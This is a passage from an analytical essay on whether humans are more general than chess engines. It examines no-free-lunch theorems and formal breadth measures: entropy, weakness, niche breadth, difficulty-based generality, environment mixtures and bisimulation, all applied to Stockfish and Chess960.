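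Which replies the player examines in training also matters. Once the player knows what one move guarantees, it can reject another move after finding a single reply that leaves it with less, and checking more replies to that move wastes time. Alpha-beta search in chess engines skips branches for the same reason, so its advantage over plain search does not depend on any special feature of chess.

The gains can be fairly large. Suppose a player has 30 moves with 30 replies each, payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the player has time to check 30 replies. By Wolpert and Macready's formulas, a player who checks every reply to one move can expect a guaranteed payoff about 36 percent higher than one who checks none. Checking one reply to each of the 30 moves raises it by only about 3 percent.

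Searching for refutations is what engines do best, but it gives an advantage to anyone who does it, in any game whose rules they know. Stockfish is programmed with only the rules of chess and its variants, so it cannot use its search in other games, whereas a person who has just learned a new board game can reject a refuted move at once. The exception also does not cover every situation that involves competitors. Wolpert and Macready find that the tie returns in typical biological evolution, where species adapt to one another but nobody selects a champion to face an outside opponent.

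### Does it follow that general intelligence is impossible?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that humans are general, argue that any definition of artificial general intelligence that claims true generality conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, because no single method works best on every problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion, that nobody can define general learning without assuming some distribution of tasks.

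The modest conclusion seems right, but the stronger one has several problems. Being general does not require being the best at everything, and people who call humans general know that engines beat humans at chess. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, even Stockfish does no better than a program that moves at random, so if this average makes human generality look like an illusion, it does the same to Stockfish's skill. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, but the theorems don't apply to it because its weights are not uniform.

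Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on the theorems. An agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so an agent that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it on those. This is plausible for tasks that have nothing in common. But effort spent on one task often helps with another, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share structure. They add that it can also hurt performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

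The usual reply to the argument from the theorems is that the real world is not a uniform draw from all possible problems. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, makes this reply and notes that the theorems hold only over the entire set of possible sequences. The reply is a good one, because a uniform draw would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce a world with regular laws. Fewer than one function in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than a full list of its values.

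*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, calls the theorems uninteresting because we only need an intelligence that performs well in most environments, not in all. This argument fails if "most" means a simple majority of all possible problems, because every search method reaches a given score on the same number of them. It works only if "most" already refers to some other weighting of the problems.

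The same post discusses a possible stronger theorem that would make generalists hopelessly weak compared with specialists. In its example, a mind's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific ability. Minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) would have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. If all three took equal effort to build, the specialist would be the best choice. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that such a world is conceivable.

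*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to a stronger theorem, with results that also hold for sets of problems that are not closed under permutation. It defines an algorithm's bias towards a target as the amount by which its success rate per query exceeds that of random sampling, and proves that an algorithm's biases towards all targets of a given size add up to zero. If a target makes up one thousandth of the search space, an algorithm can beat chance by ten percentage points on at most about 1 percent of such targets. But the theorem counts every possible target equally, including arbitrary collections of items that nobody would look for, so the reply about uniform draws applies here too.

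### Which distribution to use instead

We can reject the uniform average without knowing what should replace it. Wolpert and Macready anticipated the reply in 1997 and warned that structure in the problems gives us a reason to prefer one method over another only if we know the structure and the method uses it. They supported this with a theorem showing that the methods tie again if we average over all possible distributions of problems instead of over the problems themselves.

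In the three-point example, suppose we know that the values either never fall or never rise from A to C, but not which. Six functions remain, and each point has the value 1 in three of them, so it makes no difference where the search starts. Even this vague knowledge helps a little with the second query. Trying A and C finds a 1 for five of the six functions, while trying A and B finds one for only four.

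*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that the regularity of nature makes some strategies of inquiry better than others, but that we have no reason to believe the strategy scientists have historically followed is among them. Similarly, the world's regularity does not guarantee that humans are well suited to most of it, or that chess engines are not.

Humans and chess engines suit different distributions of environments. Wolpert and Macready describe a method's average performance as its alignment with the distribution of problems, and note that years of research on finding the shortest route through a set of cities have produced algorithms aligned with that problem. Chess programmers have done the same for chess. If we judged each agent by the environments it meets, Stockfish would do extremely well, because people use it almost entirely for chess.

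But we may not need to know the exact distribution to compare an engine with a human. Suppose the engine has value 0.95 at chess and 0 at everything else, while the human has value 0.3 at chess and 0.6 at everything else. If chess has a share w of the total weight, the engine averages 0.95w and the human averages 0.6 − 0.3w, so the human is ahead whenever w is below 0.48. With numbers like these, to rank the human higher we only have to defend the claim that chess has less than about half of the total weight. The no-free-lunch theorems don't imply that claim, but most people would accept it.

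## Formulas that measure breadth directly

A specialist and a generalist can have the same average score, so several researchers have tried to measure the spread of an agent's success separately from its amount. The obvious measure is the variance, which indicates how far results lie from their mean. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, describes two agents that both average 0.8 over five tasks. The first scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the second scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. Their variances are 0.002 and 0.16, so if generality is the inverse of the variance, the first agent is 80 times as general as the second.

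But an agent that fails every task also has no variance, so it would count as completely general, as Hernández-Orallo points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (2019). If agents can only pass or fail a task, the variance is the pass rate times the failure rate, so it provides no information beyond the average pass rate. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so even a very general agent should do better on some than on others.

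### Entropy over the contexts an agent handles

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, announced a measure of an agent's "degree of generality" that would separate general AI from narrow AI rigorously. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) gives a formula for it under the name "intellectual breadth". The formula applies to contexts, each of which combines an environment, a goal and a period of time. For each context, we take the reward the agent can expect, divide it by the resources the agent uses, and multiply by the context's weight. Dividing each result by the total gives shares p that add up to 1. The agent's breadth is the entropy of these shares:

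H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. If an agent succeeds equally in n equally weighted contexts and nowhere else, the entropy is log₂ n bits, so each extra bit means twice as many contexts.

Suppose there are five equally weighted tasks: playing chess, cooking a meal, finding city hall, filling in a tax form and comforting a friend. An engine that succeeds only at chess has a breadth of 0 bits, because all its success is in one context. A human who succeeds equally at all five has a breadth of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. So far, the formula's results match the everyday claim.

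Only the shares matter, so a person with value 0.01 at each of the five tasks also has 2.32 bits. Goertzel intends this and calls breadth "largely orthogonal" to capability. But an agent can therefore lose breadth by improving. If an agent with value 0.1 at all five tasks learns to play perfect chess, its breadth falls from 2.32 to 1.43 bits, even though it is just as good at the other four tasks as before.

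Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, avoids this in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) by calling one system more adaptable than another if it completes all the tasks the other completes and more. Under this rule, learning something new never makes an agent narrower. But the rule cannot rank Stockfish and a human, because each completes tasks that the other does not.

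When we divide by resources, a thousandfold increase in the energy an agent needs for every task doesn't change its breadth, because the factor cancels out when we compute the shares. Breadth can change if the increase differs between tasks. For example, if two of the human's five tasks take ten times as much effort as the other three, the human's breadth drops from 2.32 to 1.89 bits.

### One game or 960

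Fischer random chess is also called Chess960 because the shuffle has 960 possible results. We could treat each starting position as a separate task, which makes 964 tasks with the four others. The engine succeeds at 960 of them and the human at all 964. If all the tasks have equal weight, both have about 9.91 bits, and the human leads by less than a hundredth of a bit.

Now suppose that success at chess means playing as well as an engine. The human then fails all 960 chess tasks but succeeds at the other four, which gives them 2 bits, while the engine still has 9.91. Counting chess as a single task, with the same threshold, would reverse the ranking by giving the human 2 bits and the engine none, although neither agent's abilities would have changed.

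The result gets worse for the human if the 960 positions share the weight that chess had before, a fifth of the total, as one might argue they should. The engine still gets 9.91 bits because the formula divides by the engine's own total, which scales the small weights back up. The human gets only 4.30 bits, even if they succeed at chess, because most of their success is now in four heavily weighted tasks.

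| How the list treats chess | Chess level required | Engine (bits) | Human (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task of five | Beginner | 0 | 2.32 |
| One task of five | Engine | 0 | 2.00 |
| 960 tasks of 964, all with equal weight | Beginner | 9.91 | 9.91 |
| 960 tasks of 964, all with equal weight | Engine | 9.91 | 2.00 |
| 960 tasks that share a fifth of the weight | Beginner | 9.91 | 4.30 |
| 960 tasks that share a fifth of the weight | Engine | 9.91 | 2.00 |

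If we split each of the five tasks into 960 equal parts, the human has 12.23 bits and the engine 9.91, so the original gap of 2.32 bits returns. But we have no reason to think that cooking and chess have the same number of parts. The rules of Chess960 fix the number of starting positions, whereas there is no agreed list of the meals one could cook or the ways a friend could be unhappy. Goertzel's formula therefore gives a meaningful comparison only after people agree on how to divide the world into contexts.

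### Counting the tasks a policy satisfies

Bennett's own measure, from *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), counts tasks more literally. It starts with a vocabulary, a finite set of facts that may or may not hold. A statement is a combination of facts that can hold together, and its extension is the set of all statements that include it. A statement that asserts little has a large extension. Bennett calls the size of the extension the statement's weakness and treats greater weakness as an advantage. Chess fits this scheme if the situations are board positions, the decisions are sequences of moves, and a decision is correct if it ends in victory.

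If all tasks are equally likely, a policy whose extension has size Z satisfies 2^Z tasks, by Bennett's count. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), by Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, gives a clearer version of the proof. An agent that has learned one task faces a wider one, which adds a random set of correct outputs from those the agent hasn't seen. The agent's policy stays correct if it allows every output in the set. With ten unseen outputs, there are 1,024 possible sets. A policy that allows six of the outputs stays correct for 64 of the sets, and one that allows nine stays correct for 512. The least restrictive policy that fits what the agent already knows therefore has the best chance of working on the wider task. Equal weights produce a tie in the no-free-lunch theorems but not here, because a policy can allow many outputs at once instead of only one.

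Bennett tested the idea on binary arithmetic with four-bit inputs. A program received some of the 16 possible examples and then chose either the weakest or the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis recovered the whole rule in 68 percent of trials and the shortest in 24 percent. For multiplication, the figures were 46 and 21 percent. With only six examples of addition, the rates were nearly equal, at 11 and 10 percent. These are toy problems, but the results give some reason to think weakness is a better guide to generalisation than brevity.

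A drawback of using weakness to measure breadth is that a policy gets credit for everything it does not rule out. Bennett notes that with no information about the task, the best hypothesis is one that assumes nothing. This is reasonable for a hypothesis, but a chess player has to choose a move, which rules out the others.

The count is also even more sensitive than entropy to splitting tasks. Suppose for simplicity that each task an agent can do adds one output to the extension of its policy. If chess is one task of five, the engine satisfies 2 tasks in Bennett's sense and the human satisfies 32. If chess is split into 960 tasks and the threshold is set at engine level, the human satisfies 16 and the engine satisfies 2^960, or about 10^289.

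Bennett states that weakness depends on the vocabulary, and *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) proposes choosing the vocabulary with the greatest "utility" for a task, defined as the difference in weakness between the weakest and the strongest correct policies. This may well help an agent learn the task. But the best vocabulary for chess might not be the best one for cooking, so we still lack a common vocabulary for comparing an engine with a human.

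### What ecologists do about availability

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare species that eat many foods with species that eat few. In *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968), Richard Levins measured the breadth of a species' niche as

B = 1/Σp²

where p is the share of its diet or time that goes to each food or habitat. A species that eats five foods equally has a breadth of 5. One that gets 90 percent of its diet from a single food and 2.5 percent from each of the other four has a breadth of 1.23. B is an effective number of contexts, whereas entropy is in bits, but splitting affects both in much the same way. The engine's B rises from 1 to 960 when we split chess.

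In 1978, Stuart Hurlbert argued that such a measure should take account of what is available. A bird that eats mostly beetles may be choosy, or it may live in a place with little else to eat. Hurlbert's version is

B′ = 1/Σ(p²/a)

where a is the share of each food among everything available. B′ is 1 if the species uses each food in proportion to its availability, and it falls as the species becomes more selective.

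Hurlbert's formula removes the effect of splitting, as long as the parts divide the availability of the whole among them. If each of our five tasks makes up a fifth of what is available, the engine has B′ = 0.2 and the human has B′ = 1. After chess is split into 960 tasks, each has an availability of 1/4,800. The sum for the engine is 960 × (1/960)² × 4,800 = 5, so its B′ is still 0.2. If the threshold for chess rises to engine level, the human's B′ is 0.8 before and after the split.

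To calculate B′, we need to know the availabilities. An ecologist can count beetles, but it is less clear what to count for an engine and a human. If we use each agent's encountered set, which for Stockfish consists almost entirely of chess, the engine's B′ is close to 1 and it counts as a generalist in its own habitat. To compare the two agents, we have to place them in a common world. If chess makes up a share w of that world, the engine has B′ = w, and a human who fails at engine-level chess but copes equally well with everything else has B′ = 1 − w. The human is broader if chess makes up less than half of the world, which is close to the condition for the human to have the higher average. Hurlbert's correction therefore works without an agreed division into tasks, but only if we can agree on how much of the world is chess.

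### Discounting similar tasks

Another remedy is to keep the long list and discount tasks that are similar to each other. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed this for species in 2012, since a forest with ten kinds of pine is less diverse than one with ten unrelated kinds of tree. Every pair of tasks gets a similarity between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, each task in the competence set counts as 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all tasks in the set, including itself. For example, 960 identical tasks would count as 1/960 each and add up to one task.

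Suppose any two Chess960 starting positions have a similarity of 0.95 and the other tasks resemble neither chess nor each other. The engine's 960 tasks then count as 1.05 tasks. The human's tasks count as 5.05 if beginner-level chess is enough, and as 4 if engine-level chess is required. The human is broader in both cases, as most people would expect.

With a similarity of 0.5 the engine would have about 2 tasks, and with 0.1 it would have 9.9. Its total exceeds that of a human who fails at chess only if the similarity is below about 0.25. Few people would rate two starting positions of the same game as that dissimilar, especially as the rules for winning are identical. This seems a fairly good argument that the engine is narrower on this list. It would be stronger if we also split up the human's other tasks, since any differences between them would add to the human's total.

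The weak point is the source of the similarities. If they measure how far skill at one task carries over to another, they depend on the agent. A club player who has memorised openings loses that advantage when the pieces start in a shuffled order, while a beginner who knows none is hardly affected. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) treats intelligence as a property of an agent in a context and calls it "task-particular", because different contexts require different trade-offs. On this view, there is little reason to expect one table of similarities to suit both humans and engines. If people fill in the table by judging which tasks look alike, the measure will reflect distinctions that matter to people.

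### Ordering tasks by difficulty

Hernández-Orallo arranges tasks by difficulty instead of by kind, and calls an agent general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the agent does acceptably, for instance by answering correctly at least 70 percent of the time. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

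generality = 1/spread

Capability is the area under the curve of the agent's success against task difficulty. The spread depends on how that area is distributed across difficulties. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing harder, the two terms under the root cancel, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. An agent with the same capability that fails some easy tasks and solves some hard ones has a larger spread and lower generality.

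Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and each of our five kinds of task makes up a fifth of the tasks at every level. The engine solves all the chess tasks and nothing else, so ψ is 0.2 at every level. Its capability is 2, its spread is 4 and its generality is 0.25. A person who solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder also has a capability of 2, but their generality is infinite.

This handles the threshold much better than entropy does. Hernández-Orallo treats a change of threshold as a change of task, so beating a beginner and beating Stockfish are separate tasks, and the second is much harder. The person in the example loses to Stockfish, but this doesn't reduce their generality, because they also fail every other task that hard.

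Splitting chess into 960 tasks at every level of difficulty, alongside four other tasks, still raises the engine's capability to 9.96 and its generality to 1.56. The person's generality stays infinite, because someone who solves every task up to a certain level still does so after the split. But real people fail some easy tasks, so their generality is finite and the engine could overtake them.

Researchers have since applied the metric to people, animals and machines. They used a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for an agent that does equally well at every difficulty. In a test with 23 mazes, 496 people averaged 0.31. About 13 percent of them had negative scores, so they tended to fail on the easier mazes. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03, so the two seem to be different things.

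A test that compared 48 people with 12 computer systems on series of letters is closer to the chess engine's case. It measured the difficulty of each series with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. The people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most people, because they solved some difficult series of that type and failed on simpler ones with other patterns. A chess engine on a mixed list of tasks would presumably show the same profile more strongly.

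Humans were also more general than macaques and six neural networks at recognising distorted objects. But the machines were more general than the humans on one set of reinforcement-learning environments, so the formula doesn't guarantee that humans come out ahead. This makes the results in their favour more informative. All the AI systems in these tests date from 2021 or earlier, so we can't use the results to judge current models. The data also included chess competitions. If each opponent counts as a task and the opponent's strength as its difficulty, a player who beats everyone weaker and loses to everyone stronger has infinite generality, even if they can only play chess.

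The result now depends on how difficulty is measured. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) measures a task's difficulty by the complexity of a policy that solves it acceptably, not by the complexity of the task itself. Legg and Hutter's complicated environment where doing nothing earns the full reward is trivial on this scale. Chess would cover a wide range of difficulties, since a fairly short program can beat an opponent that moves at random, while any program that beats Stockfish is presumably long or needs a great deal of computing time. Finding city hall might also rank as difficult, because a policy for it has to include seeing and walking, even though people find both easy.

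One can instead derive a task's difficulty from how many members of a population fail at it, but the result then depends on the population. Suppose the population consists of a thousand copies of Stockfish and one person. Playing chess at engine level is then an easy task, because almost every member succeeds at it, and finding city hall is a hard one. Stockfish solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, so it counts as perfectly general. The person fails at the easy tasks and succeeds at the hard ones, so they look like an unusual specialist. A population made up mostly of people would give the opposite result.

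### Scales in words

Some recent proposals rate generality in words. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, which amounts to the size of its competence set. They propose five levels to replace an older division into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a level-four agent as able to operate successfully across most human cognitive task domains, and a level-five agent as able to do so across all of them.

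Such scales are easier to use than the formulas, but "the majority" has no meaning without a list of domains. Stockfish is far from level four if chess is one domain among many, but it would reach that level if each Chess960 position counted as a separate domain. Nobody would divide domains that finely, so in practice the scale gives the expected answer. It also counts only human tasks, which favours humans. Bennett objects that human-level performance across a broad range of tasks is, if anything, "too easy to quantify", because there are so many ways to quantify it.

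## Trying to prove that a chess engine's environments are narrower

If a human can do everything a chess engine can do and more, we can call the human broader without agreeing on weights, difficulties or a list of tasks. The simplest proof is that humans play chess and also cook, find city hall and comfort their friends, so the set of environments a human copes with contains the engine's set and is larger.

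To make this exact, we fix an environment class M and a threshold for each environment in it. The proof then needs two premises:

- Wherever the engine reaches the threshold, the human reaches it too.
- In at least one environment in M, the human reaches the threshold and the engine does not.

The human's competence set therefore strictly contains the engine's. This makes the human broader by any measure that always grows when a set gains a member.

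Some measures don't grow in this way. A weighted measure stays the same if the extra environment has zero weight, and a count stays the same if the set is already infinite. Goertzel's entropy can even shrink, so an engine can score higher than a human who succeeds at everything the engine succeeds at.

The premise about an extra environment is easy to satisfy, even if we allow only typed chess moves. In a selfmate problem, White has to force Black to deliver checkmate. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (Zhang, 2022) discusses one that Wolfgang Pauly composed in 1912, with a limit of two moves. White could checkmate Black at once by promoting a pawn to a knight on g8, but that would fail the problem. The only solution is to promote a different pawn to a knight on c8. People solve such problems, whereas Stockfish plays for the ordinary win and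 would presumably take the immediate mate. We count selfmate as a new environment because we treat the goal as part of the environment. Some researchers would call it a new task in the same environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), for instance, treats finding the exit of a maze and patrolling its corridors as two tasks in one environment.

The premise that the human copes wherever the engine does is much harder to defend.

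### Where the inclusion fails

The premise may hold if coping means beating a beginner at a relaxed pace, but not if it means playing as well as Stockfish, in which case we need weights again.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that humans can't seem to learn to match the best chess AIs, "at least within the time limits of the game". Without time limits, a person could carry out Stockfish's program by hand and play the same moves. If Stockfish searches 500 million positions in a second, a person working through one position a minute without sleep would need about 950 years to reproduce that second. The premise would then hold only for a person who could live long enough to finish, and it would hold equally for any general-purpose computer with the right software. A person with a laptop can get the same moves much faster by running Stockfish and copying them, but that proves only the undisputed point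 that a human with an engine is broader than the engine alone.

Very short time limits cause the opposite problem. If every move has to be made within a hundredth of a second, a person loses on time even to an opponent that moves at random. The formal framework doesn't measure how long a step takes, so the definition of M has to specify which time limits it includes.

The two agents also use different interfaces. Stockfish receives a position as a line of text and returns a move as text, while a tournament player looks at a board and moves wooden pieces. A formal environment has a fixed set of observations and actions. On a strict reading of that definition, the engine and the tournament player share no environments, so neither agent's set of environments can contain the other's. *Lifeworld Analysis* similarly argues that agents with different senses and abilities inhabit different task environments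 even when their surroundings and goals are identical.

We can fix this with an adapter. A person can read chess notation and type moves, but the engine needs extra equipment or a helper to use a physical board. Allowing only typed moves excludes most of what people do, while requiring a physical board without the equipment or helper makes the engine fail even at chess.

Finally, the premise cannot hold if M contains every computable environment, because M would then include the kind Leike and Hutter use, such as one that rewards only the move Stockfish would choose. So M has to exclude environments built around one agent's behavior.

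A weaker kind of comparison avoids some of these problems. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which trained agents on a huge range of simulated games, scales each score by what a strong mix of known agents achieves on that task. It then sorts each agent's scores from worst to best and compares agents at each percentile, even when the scores there come from different tasks. One agent is better than another if its score is at least as high at every percentile up to the 50th and higher at one or more of them.

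Suppose the engine scores 1 at chess and 0 at four other tasks, while the human scores 0.3 at chess and 0.6 at the others. From lowest to highest, the engine's scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the human's are 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6. The engine is ahead only at the top, which doesn't count, so the human ranks higher even though the engine is better at chess. But if chess made up 60 percent of the tasks, the engine would be ahead between the 40th and 50th percentiles, and neither agent would rank above the other. The choice of tasks still matters, though less than it did for entropy.

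*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proposes a way to rank any two agents. It uses an ultrafilter, a consistent rule that, for every set of environments, makes either that set or its complement decisive. One agent ranks above another if the set of environments in which it does better is decisive. However, the ranking depends on which ultrafilter is chosen, and some ultrafilters make the set of chess environments decisive.

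### One world, one environment

We can try the same proof on encountered sets, since the engine encounters only chess, while a person who plays chess also encounters many other environments. If the members of the sets are individual games, the engine's set is not contained in the person's, because copies of Stockfish play many games that no person has played. If the members are kinds of environment, the engine's set is contained in the person's, but we have to define what counts as a kind.

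The formalism makes this awkward, because a mixture of environments is itself an environment. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, give an exact construction. Take environments μ₁, μ₂ and so on, with positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. Let Pᵢ(h) be the probability that μᵢ produces the observations and rewards in the history h, given the agent's actions. After h, the mixture produces the next observation and reward x with probability

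(w₁P₁(hx) + w₂P₂(hx) + …) / (w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h) + …)

For example, suppose the opponent is equally likely to be a beginner or a grandmaster, and the first reply is one that the grandmaster plays 80 percent of the time and the beginner 20 percent. From then on, the mixture behaves like the grandmaster with probability 0.8 and like the beginner with probability 0.2. The opponent's identity is a hidden variable that the history gradually reveals. An agent's value in the mixture is the average of its values against each opponent, weighted by their initial probabilities, so a player who scores 0.9 against the beginner and 0.1 against the grandmaster has a value of 0.5.

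Researchers often switch between the two descriptions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a video game that generates a new level at random for each episode. We can call each level an environment, or call the whole game one environment in which the level is a hidden variable. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes an agent that has seen only some of the levels as facing a single process, which starts each episode by drawing one of the possible environments that fit the evidence. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the ideal agent treats a whole class of candidate environments as one "universal mixture environment" and acts optimally in it.

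Alexander and colleagues use the construction to prove that, for a weighted average of performance across environments, there is a single environment in which every agent's value equals its score on that average. The theorem applies when the weights add up to 1 and expected total rewards stay between −1 and 1 at every step. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence meets these conditions once we scale its weights to add up to 1. So we can't tell from such an average whether an agent faces many environments or one.

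With Legg and Hutter's weights, no computer can simulate the single environment, so it lies outside the class that it averages over. It also has to involve chance, because *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that no single deterministic environment can be a good measure of intelligence. In a deterministic environment, an agent that recites the right memorised actions does as well as one that works them out.

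A person's single environment is the physical world. The chess engine's computer is in the same world, so the human and the engine face the same environment. Some definitions of intelligence refer to many environments and others to one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Legg and Hutter, whose agent achieves goals in "a wide range of environments", and the AI researcher Pei Wang, whose system adapts to "its environment". Given the mixture theorem, the plural and the singular need not mean different things.

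To have many environments again, we have to divide the world into parts. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019) notes that researchers who use simulated worlds similarly assume that the ability to handle the whole world separates into abilities to handle parts of it, which can later be combined. Chess is easy to separate from the rest of the world, and a simulation can capture it completely. But people could disagree about whether someone cooking dinner for an unhappy friend is in one environment or two.

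In one case, we can compare the environments without cutting anything. Suppose an operator types each of the opponent's moves into Stockfish and reads out its replies. Everything the engine receives comes from the operator, so any two histories that give the engine different inputs also look different to the operator. The operator can also tell apart histories that give the engine the same inputs, such as the same game played in two different halls. The engine's environment is therefore a coarser version of the operator's, whatever weights we choose. This proof covers only what an agent can perceive, and most engines have no operator. For example, a server can analyse thousands of positions that no person ever looks at.

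### Whether chess could contain everything else

One could also argue that chess is not narrow, because chess positions can represent other problems. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. "Complete" means that chess belongs to this class and that a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into a chess position from which White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

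In this version of chess, the starting position is part of the problem, and the number of pieces can grow with the board. The proof translates a game about logical formulas, already known to be EXPTIME-complete, into chess. In that game, as Zhang explains, each player controls some variables that are either true or false. On each turn, a player flips one of their own variables, and they lose if their "losing formula" is then true. The chess version works as follows:

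- Each variable has its own small region of the board, where a player changes its value by moving a rook.
- The value determines which exits from the region are open to the queens.
- If Black's losing formula is true when White is to move, White's queens can leave through the matching exits and reach regions that stand for the parts of the formula.
- From there, one of the queens can enter a final region and checkmate the Black king.

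The construction for Black is similar. According to *Regular Boardgames* (2017), the whole construction needs only queens, rooks, bishops, deadlocked pawns and the two kings.

Suppose you want to know whether you can visit six shops before they close. A computer could turn the map and the opening hours into a position on an enormous chessboard that White can win if and only if the errands are possible. A perfect player of generalised chess could then answer this question and any other in EXPTIME. For this reason, *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) expresses the hope that studying chess may reveal general methods for such problems. It also notes that most chess programming methods are less general because they deal only with the 8-by-8 board.

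Because of that restriction, the argument fails for real engines. Complexity theory measures how effort grows as a problem gets larger, but ordinary chess has a fixed size. It has a finite number of positions, so a finite table could in principle list the right result for each. Martin remarks in *On the Complexity of a Derivative Chess Problem* that finite games like this have zero complexity. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, an online catalogue, also distinguishes ordinary chess, a finite game, from its EXPTIME-complete generalisations.

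We can prove that the ordinary board cannot represent everything in EXPTIME. If a computer could quickly translate every such problem into an 8-by-8 position, it could look up the position in the finite table and solve every problem in the class quickly. But some of those problems have no quick solution. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, describe EXPTIME-completeness as one of the few true lower bounds in complexity theory, since it implies that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

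The theorem also relies on extremely long games. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) summarises how hard it is to decide whether White can win within k moves. If k is fixed, a computer can find the answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the board size. If k grows as a power of the board size, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The problem is EXPTIME-complete only if k grows exponentially or has no limit.

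Even an engine for boards of every size would not be broad in the everyday sense. Demaine and Hearn list checkers and Go as EXPTIME-complete too, and Zhang proves the same for selfmates. Each of these games can be translated into the others, so a perfect player of any one would count as able to play them all. But Deep Blue couldn't play checkers, and knowing that a translation into giant chess positions exists wouldn't have helped. Someone would have had to carry out the translation and build an engine for the giant board, whereas a person can run errands without either.

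### When two environments count as the same

Translation counts too many environments as the same, so we need a stricter rule. The strictest reasonable one is isomorphism. Two environments are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by relabelling their observations and actions. Under this rule, chess with moves typed in German is the same environment as chess with moves typed in English.

Two isomorphic environments can still differ in ways that matter to an agent. In one game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This game is isomorphic to tic-tac-toe, because the nine numbers can be arranged in a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Yet most people find the number version harder, and a tic-tac-toe program cannot play it until someone relabels the moves.

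Environments that hardly differ can also count as distinct under isomorphism. Two mirror-image starting positions in Fischer random chess are not isomorphic, but only because the squares where the king and rook land after castling are not mirrored. So this rule removes very few duplicates for either agent. *Extended Intelligence* considers a similar rule, on which tasks are distinct if their mathematical descriptions differ and one does not reduce to the other. It objects that two theorists may describe the same task differently, and that many different tasks have formally identical descriptions.

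Bisimulation ignores details that never affect the reward. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and lead with the same probabilities to states that are also bisimilar. If only the result of the game counts, a tournament hall in Oslo and one in Chennai are the same environment for both a human player and an engine, but if the human also enjoys the view, the halls differ for the human. The breadth of the human's environments therefore depends on what we take human rewards to be.

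Under exact bisimulation, a tiny change in one probability can mean that two states are no longer bisimilar. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) replaces exact bisimulation with a distance, so that these states stay close after a slight change. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the distance to states in different environments and proves that it satisfies the triangle inequality, so two environments that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. It also derives limits on how much an agent can lose by carrying a policy over from one environment to another. A distance like this could replace human judgments of how similar starting positions are. But calculating it requires a model of both environments, which we have for chess but not for a kitchen.

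It also requires both environments to have the same actions, as *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out about bisimulation metrics in general. The taxonomy recommends homomorphisms where the actions differ. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) describes a homomorphism as a map from one decision process to another. We could map every hand movement that puts a knight on f3 to the typed move Nf3, and the person at the board would then face the same environment as the engine. But no typed move corresponds to knocking over a piece by accident. Mapping the actions this way removes much of the variety that made the human's environment seem wider.

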